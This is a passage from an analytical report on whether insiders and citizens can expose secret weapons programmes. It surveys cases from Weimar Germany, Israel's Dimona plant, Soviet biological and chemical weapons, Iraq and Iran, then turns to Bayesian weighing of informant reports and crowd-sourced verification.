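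Ossietzky's daughter later asked the courts to reopen the case and acquit him. A Berlin court refused in 1991, and the Federal Court of Justice rejected her appeal in December 1992. The Federal Court did not decide whether the judges of 1931 had applied the law correctly, because an error of law is not a ground for reopening a German criminal case. She needed new facts or evidence, and her main argument was that the French army had already known what Kreiser published. The writer Kurt Tucholsky had made the same claim in *Für Carl v. Ossietzky*, arguing that the article had betrayed nothing.

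The evidence for this claim was thin. One historian said that the French had followed every step of German rearmament, but he could not show a source for the facts in the article. The French intelligence report he relied on was dated 18 March 1929, six days after the article appeared, and the French archive would not release the papers behind it. A second historian thought that the Allies had known of serious violations and that the article had added details. The court held this against Ossietzky, because the conviction rested on those details. An inspectorate would have valued the article for the same details. It already knew that Germany was cheating, and it could have used the name and location of a disguised unit to decide where to look.

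### Vanunu and the Dimona photographs

Mordechai Vanunu worked for almost nine years as a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Before he left in 1985 he smuggled in a camera and took about 60 photographs, many of them in a hidden underground plant that separated plutonium for weapons. American officials had visited Dimona in the 1960s without finding this plant. In 1986 Vanunu took his story to *The Sunday Times* in London.

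The newspaper had published forged Hitler diaries three years earlier and was wary of another hoax. It asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, to question Vanunu about the chemical processes and equipment. Theodore Taylor, a former designer of American nuclear weapons, examined the photographs and Vanunu's testimony. Both found the account credible. They could check it because Vanunu gave his name, had pictures and could answer questions.

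Many outsiders had estimated that Israel had about two dozen warheads at most. Vanunu described a plant that separated about 1.2 kilograms of plutonium a week for some 34 weeks a year, or roughly 40 kilograms a year. At 4 kilograms per warhead, that is enough for ten warheads a year. The newspaper concluded that Israel had built between 100 and 200. Vanunu also described the production of lithium-6 and tritium, which suggested that Israel was working on more powerful weapons than simple fission bombs.

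His evidence was stronger on what the plant did than on the size of the arsenal. A reactor of Dimona's type makes very roughly one gram of plutonium per day for each megawatt of power. At its declared power of about 26 megawatts, running 300 days a year, it would make only about 8 kilograms a year. Either Israel had secretly raised the power about fivefold to reach Vanunu's figure, or he had mistaken an unusually productive week for a typical one. He worked with the plutonium, not at the reactor, so he could not tell which. Widely used estimates today are around 90 warheads, below the newspaper's range but far above most earlier guesses.

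Vanunu was in danger during the weeks *The Sunday Times* spent checking his account. The newspaper showed some of his material to the Israeli embassy for comment, and a rival paper printed his photograph and called the story a possible hoax. On 30 September a woman working for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, persuaded him to fly with her to Rome. Agents there drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. He was already a prisoner when *The Sunday Times* published his account on 5 October.

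An Israeli court tried him in secret and in 1988 sentenced him to eighteen years for treason and espionage. He served the full term, more than eleven years of it in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004 the government forbade him to leave the country or to speak to foreigners without permission. It renewed these restrictions year after year, and courts jailed him again for breaking them.

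Vanunu had not reported a treaty violation, because Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had no right to inspect the plant. Israel did have an agreement with Norway, which had sold it heavy water for the reactor in 1959 on condition that Israel used it peacefully and allowed inspections. Norway asked to inspect the heavy water after the article appeared, and Israel refused. The United States did not cut off aid to Israel, which still neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons.

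### What Portnoy's conditions leave out

Both countries had people willing to speak, but Vanunu's case shows that an inspectorate might have to wait a long time for one. About 150 people had access to the underground plant, which had been running for around twenty years before he described it in public. Melman was right that one person could expose a large secret, but by the time Vanunu spoke, Israel had built most of the arsenal he revealed.

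The informants also understood what they saw, and outsiders could test the most important claims. Both countries lacked a safe channel for disclosure. Vanunu and the German journalists used the press because no international body offered them protection, and their own countries' laws treated the disclosure as a crime. Sandmayer's death shows that even a body with money for informers is of little use to someone who cannot reach it safely.

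Portnoy's four conditions concern only getting a true report to the inspectorate. The Allies had true reports about Germany by other means, from their own inspectors as well as the disclosures, and still chose not to act. France had foreseen part of this problem in 1919, when it proposed requiring the League's Council to investigate German violations. President Woodrow Wilson objected to anything automatic, and the final treaty let the Council investigate if a majority thought it necessary. An automatic investigation would have made the evidence of 1926 harder to ignore, but the Allies would have learned little from it that they did not already know, and they would still have had to decide whether to risk the Locarno settlement over the violations.

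## The Soviet biological and chemical weapons programmes: thousands of insiders and few reports

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the hardest case for anyone who believes that large secret projects leak. German newspapers wrote about their country's secret rearmament while it was going on, and only about 150 people had access to Israel's underground plant. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and broke a treaty the Soviet Union had signed, yet the first insider known to have disclosed it came forward more than 14 years after the treaty took effect.

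### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), Britain's draft would also have banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions. The convention came into force in March 1975 without an inspectorate. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

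A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a large expansion of its existing programme. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had argued that genetic engineering could produce more effective weapons, such as germs that resist antibiotics. According to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, several former weapons scientists said he cared more about power and research money than about the weapons.

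Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an agency founded in 1973 or 1974 that officially developed medicines. Its institutes included Vector, a virus research centre in Siberia, and others in Leningrad and at Obolensk, near Moscow. A plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could make anthrax by the ton. The defence, agriculture and health ministries had laboratories too, and Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in all, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

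Published estimates of the workforce differ partly because they count different people. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman 1999), the memoir of Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, Ken Alibek, gives a total of more than 60,000 in the late 1980s, about half of them in Biopreparat. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a book review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, gives 65,000. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives 70,000, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers in Biopreparat. That total also comes from Alibek, so it does not confirm the one in his memoir. *Biological Weapons*, an audit by the US government's GAO, counts up to 15,000 scientists and researchers at the former weapons institutes. *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons*, an obituary in The Irish Times, mentions only several thousand scientists and technicians in Biopreparat.

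### Why insiders kept silent

A presentation from the University of Maryland (2013) describes the cover stories, which the Soviets called legends. Outsiders and ordinary staff heard that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 percent of its work was civilian. More trusted employees heard that they were developing defences against biological attack. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, 30 of 4,200 employees had this clearance.

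Many others must have guessed. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said that a person would have to be very young not to understand what the work was for. But the KGB, the Soviet security service, had two departments in every institute that controlled the documents and all communications. Someone who guessed correctly would have had trouble proving it or telling anyone outside.

Alibek's career shows how the system handled a doubtful recruit. In 1975 a man in civilian clothes interviewed him at his military medical school and offered him secret work on biological defence. At his first posting he signed a pledge of silence. A KGB officer then told him that a treaty banned biological weapons, that the United States had signed it too, and that the Americans were lying. Alibek believed him. The conversation took five minutes, and he says no official ever raised an ethical question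 with him again.

Some of the new recruits were repelled by the work, but nobody in Alibek's training group left the programme. One of his friends asked how doctors could do such a thing. Alibek tried to leave by having his father, a wounded war veteran, ask the defence minister to transfer his son closer to home. The minister politely refused. Alibek came to enjoy the research and the status, and eventually earned as much as a government minister.

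Other Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the convention. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, reported that it had come into force but did not print the provisions that said what it banned. A scientist could therefore know that he was making a weapon without knowing that this was illegal. Portnoy had listed such ignorance of the law as a separate obstacle to reporting.

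The KGB also gave briefings at the institutes about a secret American programme, without offering evidence. The United States had unintentionally supported this story by using a double agent, run by the FBI and the US Army, to tell the Soviets until 1971 that the American programme was continuing, although President Richard Nixon had ended it in 1969. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the deception might have led to a massive expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Leitenberg later concluded from his interviews that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. Either way, a scientist who believed the KGB would have thought that reporting the Soviet programme would disarm his own country and leave its enemy armed.

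### The deaths at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 68 people. Alibek later said in the Frontline interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov* that the plant had probably released no more than 100 grams.

News of the deaths reached Russian émigré newspapers in West Germany within a year, but reliable evidence of the cause did not. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was a good cover story because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock, so doctors and relatives could see the disease but could not tell where it came from. Soviet health officials presented the story to American scientists in 1988, and several found it plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. Christopher Davis, who worked for British defence intelligence, told Frontline, in *Dr. Christopher Davis*,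 that academics had cast doubt on suspicions of a Soviet programme throughout the 1980s.

Soviet officials were still defending the story a decade after the accident. Internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that in January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation. The defence minister objected, and the foreign ministry withdrew the proposal the next day.

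The pathologists Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg had much of the necessary evidence all along. They had examined the dead in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and hidden tissue samples and notes from the KGB. The samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, which contaminated meat could not explain. The two doctors took a serious risk to preserve this evidence, but they did not publish it until 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible. Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been on 2 April and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

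### Pasechnik's defection

Vladimir Pasechnik directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad. In October 1989 he visited an equipment manufacturer in France, told his travelling companion that he would fly home a day early, and defected to Britain instead. His wife was waiting for him at the airport in Moscow. According to Alibek, nobody had defected from Biopreparat in the previous 15 years. When officials met to discuss the damage, one of them proposed killing Pasechnik, and a KGB colonel ended the conversation.

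British intelligence had an outline of the programme but little detail about the weapons before specialists spent months questioning Pasechnik. He revealed that the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Davis, who helped to question him, learned that the Soviets were preparing plague and smallpox for use against whole populations and trying to make plague resistant to antibiotics.

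In January 1991 a British and American team visited four sites, including Pasechnik's old institute. At Obolensk the team entered a dark steel chamber, and their hosts said the light was broken. When a colleague handed Davis a small torch, one of the hosts grabbed his hand and would not let go. The inner door was badly dented. The hosts said workmen had hammered it to make it fit, but Davis concluded that the chamber had been used for explosive tests of germ weapons.

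These visits supported Pasechnik's account, but they might have achieved little without it. Biopreparat began preparing for inspectors before he defected. It had drawn up plans for an imaginary biodefence plant to explain its high-security laboratories, and by 1988 it had written a manual of answers for employees to memorise. Inspectors without inside information would have met thousands of people who had rehearsed the same story.

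The two governments used Pasechnik's information quietly. President George Bush did not mention it when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in December 1989. On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a private protest in Moscow. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions over the next 14 months when Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviets to close the programme. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Soviet documents show that he knew about it. When Alibek brought a written denial to the foreign ministry, a deputy minister said he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

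Britain and the United States did not want to weaken Gorbachev, who was allowing Germany to reunify and agreeing to deep cuts in other weapons. According to The Spectator (1993), the British press did not name Pasechnik until January 1993. As with Germany in 1926, governments that had learned of a violation put a wider political settlement first, but this time they also kept the evidence from their own voters.

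It is hard to tell how much the defection changed. The Soviet leadership had been discussing the destruction of its stockpile since November 1986, three years before any known insider spoke, because it expected a treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors. Leitenberg believes the destruction began only in late 1989, around the time Pasechnik left. The Leningrad institute lost its secret work, but research elsewhere continued.

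### Alibek's visit to America

In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation to former American weapons sites. He had believed in a secret American programme since his first posting, but he found abandoned buildings. He says that the general in charge of the military programme threatened to fire subordinates in the group if they found no evidence of American cheating. Alibek reported that there was no programme, resigned in early 1992 and fled to the United States with his family later that year. The visit removed a belief that had helped keep him silent for 16 years, although the Soviet Union was also collapsing that month, and he might have left anyway.

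Alibek gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme. Yeltsin had already admitted that it existed, but Alibek and another defector, from Pasechnik's old institute, gave the West reason to doubt that it had ended. In September 1992 Russia acknowledged the violation in a joint statement and promised access to its military laboratories. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and the three main laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

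Some of Alibek's claims are disputed. His memoir describes a meeting in 1988 about putting anthrax on SS-18 missiles, which could reach the United States. According to the University of Maryland presentation, he did not mention this when American officials questioned him, and US intelligence does not believe such a weapon existed. An inspectorate would need to check each claim separately, even when the informant had undoubtedly worked where he said he had.

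### Mirzayanov and the new nerve agents

Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, worked for 27 years at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. He also headed its counterintelligence department, which protected its secrets. His first article about the continuing chemical weapons work, in 1991, attracted no attention in the West, and the institute dismissed him a few months later. On 20 September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in *Moscow News* that Russia had secretly tested a binary weapon more powerful than any then known. A binary weapon mixes two less dangerous chemicals to form a nerve agent. The new agents became known as Novichok, or "newcomer".

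The security police arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October. Reform-minded parliamentary leaders secured his release after 11 days, according to *Post Soviet Sakharovs* (2016), but the prime minister then signed a secret retroactive decree to help the prosecution. The closed trial began in January 1994. Mirzayanov refused to attend and went back to prison, where he spent about 40 days in all, according to The Moscow Times' *Court overturns award for Mirzayanov*. Officials denied that Russia had kept developing new chemical weapons, even as prosecutors treated his account as a state secret.

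Prosecutors dropped the charges against Mirzayanov in March 1994. An article in the Congressional Record (1994) gave much of the credit to Western pressure. A Russian court later awarded him 30 million roubles, then about $15,500, but another court overturned the award. He fared far better than Ossietzky or Vanunu, perhaps because Russia had a reformist parliament in 1992 and wanted good relations with the West.

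His disclosure had much less effect on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which states began to sign four months after the article appeared. The convention bans any toxic chemical used as a weapon, but it also lists chemicals that states must declare and inspectors routinely check. Mirzayanov argued that Novichok agents were missing from the lists because Russia had kept them secret, according to Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'*. He withheld the formulas in 1992 and published chemical structures only in 2008. States added the agents to the lists in November 2019, 27 years after his article and after attackers had used one in the English city of Salisbury.

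### Person-years for each disclosure

A rough measure of how rarely insiders in the biological programme spoke is the number of person-years worked for each insider who did. A person-year is one person working for one year. The low estimate assumes that the workforce grew steadily from zero to 60,000, averaging 30,000, and counts Pasechnik, Alibek and the other defector from the Leningrad institute. The high estimate assumes a constant workforce of 70,000 and stops at the departure of Pasechnik, the only one of the three to leave before the Soviet Union collapsed.

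| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average workforce | 30,000 | 70,000 |
| Period | 1975 to 1992 (17 years) | March 1975 to October 1989 (14.5 years) |
| Person-years worked | 510,000 | 1,015,000 |
| Known disclosures | 3 | 1 |
| Person-years per disclosure | 170,000 | About 1 million |

Melman expected that building a secret missile force would take 40,000 to 80,000 man-years, and he thought one defector would be enough to expose it. At the Soviet rate of disclosure, a project of that size would produce between 0.04 and 0.5 disclosures on average, so it would more likely than not stay secret.

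But most of these person-years come from people who did not officially know what the work was for. If the whole programme had the same share of fully cleared staff as Vector, about 0.7 percent, and all the defectors came from that group, there was one disclosure for every 1,200 to 7,300 person-years of fully informed work. The rate for people who had guessed the purpose probably lies between this and the rate for all staff. The two best-known disclosures came from Pasechnik, who directed an institute, and Alibek, who was second in command of the agency. Both knew a great deal and could travel abroad.

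The count of disclosures is also uncertain because Western intelligence services had other informants whose names remain secret. Each one would lower the number of person-years per disclosure. The rate also varied over time, as all three known defectors left between 1989 and 1992, when Soviet power was failing.

Above all, nobody had invited these people to report. They had no inspectorate to write to and no legal protection, and some may never have read the treaty. The estimate measures how often people in a dictatorship gave up their careers and country to disclose a secret, not how many would have answered an inspector's question in private or sent hidden tissue samples to an international laboratory that asked for them.

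## Iraq and Iran: defectors, exile groups and false reports

Very few Soviet insiders spoke, so the main difficulty was getting any report at all. Inspectors in Iraq and Iran had many more informants. Some were right, others were wrong or repeated each other, and one made up a story that American officials used to justify a war. These cases test the last of Portnoy's conditions, that the inspectorate can tell true reports from false ones.

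### Hussein Kamel's defection

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear work, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the rest. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed many of its weapons, so it could not later prove that they were gone.

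By the spring of 1995 UNSCOM had strong evidence that Iraq had a biological programme. A government had told it about Iraq's imports of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. The tip was very accurate, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that replaced UNSCOM in 1999. UNSCOM found that Iraq had obtained or sought every material it needed to make biological agents, according to a summary on the legal database vLex. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making such agents but denied putting them into weapons.

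On 8 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected to Jordan. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, he had been in charge of developing and making the forbidden weapons. The Iraqi government did not wait to learn what he would tell the inspectors. Within two weeks it admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and it led inspectors to a large store of documents at a chicken farm. An IAEA report published by the United Nations (1995) mentions hundreds of thousands of pages on the nuclear programme alone. In *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues*, the government's own account, Al-Saadi blamed Kamel for the delay, claiming that he had kept the papers back without the government's knowledge.

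The release was still selective. The Iraq Inquiry notes that the production records for chemical weapons covered only seven months of 1988.

Kamel therefore had his largest effect before he told the inspectors anything. They first interviewed him in Amman on the evening of 22 August, two days after they collected the documents. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, the interview lasted about three hours and was conducted through an interpreter from the Jordanian court. Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its missiles, and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons himself. He said Iraq had kept blueprints, moulds for missile parts and two launchers so that it could start again. He also told the inspectors not to underestimate themselves, because Iraq had destroyed the biological weapons after their visits began.

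The notes show how easily an interviewer can spoil testimony. When Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM, asked whether Iraq had made any biological warheads for missiles, Kamel said there were very few. Ekéus suggested 25, and Kamel agreed. Iraq had given UNSCOM that number a few days earlier, so Kamel's agreement added almost no evidence for it. He was also wrong on at least one important point, denying that Iraq had started a crash programme in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel. Iraq had just admitted the programme, and the IAEA later confirmed it.

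His main statement, that the weapons no longer existed, was correct. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the United States after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had essentially destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles soon after the Gulf War. But before the invasion, American officials often cited his defection as proof that inspectors could miss a weapons programme, without mentioning that statement. The interview notes became public only a few weeks before the war.

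In February 1996 Kamel and his brother returned to Iraq after Saddam Hussein promised to pardon them, and relatives acting with Saddam's approval killed both men within days. Asia Times' *Selective reading and choice friends* (2003) reports that a cousin of Saddam who had defected with them stayed in Jordan and later went into hiding in Europe.

### Curveball

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer named Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi asked for asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks, that he had worked on them at a seed plant outside Baghdad, and that an accident there had killed twelve people. American officials knew him by the code name Curveball.

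UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, so the United States badly needed new sources. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, the Germans controlled the informant Curveball and never gave the CIA access to him. They passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The CIA used his claims in its assessments, although nobody on the American side had checked whether he was telling the truth. A presidential commission later criticised the Pentagon agency for failing even to try to validate his reporting, according to extracts reprinted by OnTheIssues.

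His claims changed the official American view. In the late 1990s intelligence agencies said that Iraq could have biological weapons. Their joint estimate of October 2002 said that Iraq did have them, and that its programme was larger than before the Gulf War. The commission, in a passage quoted by 911plus, found that the reports of the trucks were instrumental in this change and came primarily from Curveball.

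Other informants seemed to confirm his story. One came from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. He reported that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. Shortly after his first debriefing in February 2002, the CIA and a foreign intelligence service judged him a fabricator, according to 911plus. The Pentagon issued a warning about him, but analysts overlooked it and kept using his report.

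On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, described the mobile laboratories to the Security Council. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, notes that both major American investigations traced his claims about biological weapons mainly to Curveball. A few days after the speech, UN inspectors went to the seed plant and found a wall where the trucks were supposed to drive through. Their samples showed no trace of biological agents. On 7 March Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Council that his teams had seen mobile food-testing laboratories and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of forbidden work. The inspectors were right, but the governments that had relied on the story invaded less than two weeks later.

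The American agencies were slow to admit the mistake. A CIA analyst working in Iraq reported serious doubts about Curveball in 2003, but the CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until 2004. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed out that the commission's report describes, almost 200 pages in, how two analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" over his reliability. In 2011 Curveball told *The Guardian* that he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein. The story had also helped him get asylum.

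### The private interviews of 2003

Iraq also provided the closest real test of the protected interviews that Bohn had proposed. On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. Its fifth paragraph, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), let inspectors interview anyone they wished, at a place of their choice and without Iraqi observers. They could also take people and their families out of the country. Iraq had to name everyone who had worked on its weapons programmes.

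These were stronger powers than any earlier inspectorate had held, but few Iraqis agreed to private interviews. By 28 January 2003 UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for one and had held none, according to the IAEA (2003). By 7 March it had asked 38 people and 10 had agreed, 7 of them in the previous week. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* reports that the inspectors had held 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested by the time they left on 18 March. The IAEA separately interviewed 17 people about nuclear work. Only two agreed to speak alone and without a tape recorder, according to the Iraq Inquiry. No interview took place abroad.

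Many of those who refused wanted an Iraqi official in the room or a recording of the conversation. The inspectors saw both as tools of intimidation, which they often were. But they also gave the scientist some protection, because without a witness or a recording he could not prove afterwards that he had kept the government's secrets. Al Bawaba's *Iraqi scientists refuse private interviews with U.N. inspectors* (2003) reports that in January the American deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, said Saddam Hussein had ordered the killing of any scientist who cooperated, and of his family. Iraqi scientists would have found such an order believable, whether or not it existed.

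The number of scientists who accepted private interviews rose only after Iraq, under pressure from the UN, agreed to encourage them. This makes the interviews less valuable as evidence, because a scientist who agrees to speak alone on his government's instructions may also say what it has told him to say.

Interviews abroad needed more preparation than the resolution allowed for. The IAEA had to consider whether scientists and their families consented, who would protect them and whether another country would give them asylum. Even then, some relatives would probably have stayed behind. Some American officials wanted inspectors to remove scientists by force. Nadis's *Spiriting away scientists* quotes Blix's reply that his organisation was not "a defection agency". One Iraqi scientist told reporters that an inspector had suggested he leave by taking his wife abroad for diabetes treatment. He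 called this "mafia behaviour", according to Dawn, although he could hardly have said anything else in public in Baghdad. On 7 March UNMOVIC still only intended to request interviews abroad, and its inspectors had left Iraq by 18 March.

These numbers show that a legal right to a private interview is not enough to make frightened people use it. They don't measure how many scientists would reveal a violation. Iraq had no stockpiles left in 2003, so most of the people on the list had nothing to reveal, and a truthful scientist would have risked his life to tell the inspectors something they were unlikely to believe. The numbers are also not evidence of what the same people would have done in 1990, when the weapons existed.

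Interviews were still useful when inspectors could compare them with other evidence. Most of the IAEA's 17 interviews improved its understanding of Iraq's nuclear capabilities, even though most of them were taped. Without such evidence, coached witnesses could mislead inspectors for a long time. UNSCOM (1998) reported that Iraq had coached its staff for six years to give a false account of when and where it had destroyed some missile launchers. Iraq changed its story only after aerial pictures showed that no destruction had taken place at those sites at the stated time.

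### The Natanz disclosure

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference in Washington and named two secret nuclear sites in Iran, at Natanz and Arak. The group is the political wing of the Mujahedin-e Khalq, which wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic and was then on the American list of terrorist organisations. It had as strong a motive to accuse Iran as Curveball had to accuse Iraq, but its report of a secret plant at Natanz was true. The group described the plant as a site for making nuclear fuel. In December a research institute in Washington used satellite pictures to identify it more precisely as a plant for enriching uranium with centrifuges, which can produce material for reactors or bombs.

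The group said its supporters inside Iran had supplied the information. Others think an intelligence service, most likely Israel's, used the group to make the site public. In 2006 *The New Yorker* quoted an adviser to the son of Iran's last shah, who said the information came from a friendly government and had gone to more than one opposition group. American intelligence knew of the site before the press conference. No public evidence settles who told the exiles, which matters for societal verification. If Iranian workers or residents did, Natanz is one of the best examples of citizens exposing a secret programme, but if a foreign service did, the exiles only passed on what national technical means had found.

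The IAEA could inspect Natanz without knowing the answer. In September 2002 it asked Iran for a visit. After months of delay, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, went there in February 2003 and saw about 160 assembled centrifuges and underground halls meant for some 50,000. Building the plant in secret was not clearly a violation, because under the rules it then followed, Iran had to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered it.

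The clearer violation was at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran that the exile group had also named. Iran said it had developed its centrifuges without testing them on uranium. It refused to let inspectors take samples at the workshop until August 2003, after it had renovated the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges there with uranium it had not reported.

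The group's later claims were less reliable. In 2010 it claimed that a tunnel complex near Qazvin was a secret enrichment plant. American officials replied that they had known about the tunnels for years and had no reason to think they were nuclear. In 2015 the group said there was another enrichment plant under a Tehran suburb and showed a photograph of a heavy door that supposedly protected it. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis found that the picture came from the website of an Iranian company that sold such doors, and that the location of the supposed plant belonged to a firm that made identity documents.

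### How much a report should count

Bayes' rule shows how inspectors should have treated these sources. Suppose they think there is a 5 percent chance that a country has a secret plant, or odds of 1 to 19. When a report arrives, they should multiply these odds by the chance of receiving such a report if the plant exists, divided by the chance of receiving it if there is no plant.

An engineer with no reason to lie would rarely report a plant that did not exist, but an exile group that wants the government to fall might well do so. The table uses assumed figures for both. The other assumed figures are for a visit to the named building, which would find signs of a plant 80 percent of the time if there was one and misleading signs 2 percent of the time if there was not.

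| | Engineer | Exile group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a report if the plant exists | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of a report if it does not | 1% | 20% |
| Ratio | 20 | 2 |
| Probability of a plant after one report | 51% | 10% |
| After a second report that repeats the first | 51% | 10% |
| After a second, independent report of the same kind | 95% | 17% |
| After one report and a visit that finds signs | 98% | 81% |
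| After one report and a visit that finds nothing | 18% | 2% |

The exile group is more likely than the engineer to report a real plant, but its report is much weaker evidence because the group might have made the accusation even if there were no plant. A report can still be true when its source has a motive to lie, as the one about Natanz was. In the example, a successful visit raises the probability of a plant from 10 to 81 percent even when the source is poor.

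The independence of sources matters as much as their honesty. If two engineers have each seen the plant, it almost certainly exists, but if the second is repeating what the first told him, his report adds no evidence. Anonymous sources and secret channels are therefore a problem even when everyone is honest, because an inspectorate that receives the same story from two governments may not know that both heard it from one man in Germany.

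The calculation also explains why Curveball's story was so hard to disprove. Unlike a fixed plant, a mobile laboratory could have been driven away before inspectors arrived. If a visit had only a 10 percent chance of finding a real mobile laboratory, finding nothing would lower the exile group's 10 percent only to about 9 percent. Scientists' refusals of private interviews were similarly weak evidence, because frightened scientists would refuse whether or not Iraq had weapons.

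Some false reports are planted. During the 1995 interview, an IAEA official showed Kamel a document about nuclear work that had arrived by fax that April and was supposedly addressed to him. Kamel said it was full of mistakes and guessed that a foreign intelligence service had written it, and the official agreed that it was a fake. In March 2003, the IAEA found that letters the United States had given it about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were also forged. One carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than ten years before the letter's date.

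Portnoy wanted the rival government to filter citizens' reports by comparing them with its own intelligence. In Iraq the false reports came through the rival government's intelligence, so an inspectorate needs its own means of checking reports, but these are limited. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections in under four months, or more than six a day. At that rate, a government could keep the whole inspectorate busy for about two weeks by planting 100 false reports with precise addresses, which might give it enough time to empty the real site.

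## From informants to public data: satellite pictures, crowds and data centres

The institute that identified the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002 used satellite pictures that anyone could buy. Within ten years, many people carried a phone with a camera, motion sensors and an internet connection. Between 2011 and 2014, American officials and researchers began to ask whether such tools could do some of the work that Melman and Rotblat had given to informants.

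Rose Gottemoeller, then an assistant secretary of state, raised the question publicly in late 2011. As the Nuclear Threat Initiative explains, the equipment behind national technical means was ageing, and future treaties might cover smaller numbers of weapons in more countries. Gottemoeller took up Rotblat's idea, but her citizens would act with their government's approval, whereas Melman's informants would have to defy theirs. In one of her examples, a government invites its people to use their phones to help prove that it has no extra missiles in the woods. She recognised that a government might rig such a test, and that phones might be no use for finding missiles in caves.

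In 2014, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's working group, which included several US government officials, moved further away from relying on informants. It thought that inspection by the people depended too heavily on whistleblowing and overlooked the huge amount of information that people now produce for other reasons.

### Ten red balloons

Gottemoeller and the working group both cited a contest as evidence of what crowds could find. In December 2009 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moored ten red balloons in parks across the United States. It offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

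The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The person who found it got $2,000, the person who had recruited the finder got $1,000, that recruiter's recruiter got $500, and so on. Because each payment was half the one before, the total for a balloon could never exceed $4,000, however long the chain. This gave people who lived far from any balloon a reason to recruit friends who might live near one.

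The team later said it received more than 200 reported sightings, of which only 30 to 40 were accurate. It looked for places that several people had reported separately, and checked whether a report came from an internet address near the supposed balloon.

The contest was much easier than finding a secret weapon. Prize money made people willing to take part, they could report over the internet, and anyone can recognise a red balloon. Only the last of Portnoy's conditions, sorting true reports from false ones, was difficult to meet. DARPA had also put every balloon within sight of a road and sent officials who could confirm that it was real. The reward scheme would be dangerous for informants, because a chain of payments is also a record of who told whom.

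### What phones and social media could show

The working group's best examples involved things that many people could see or measure. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, volunteers in the Safecast project collected more than four million radiation readings. In 2012, Facebook users reported the theft of radioactive material from an Egyptian nuclear site well before the official media did.

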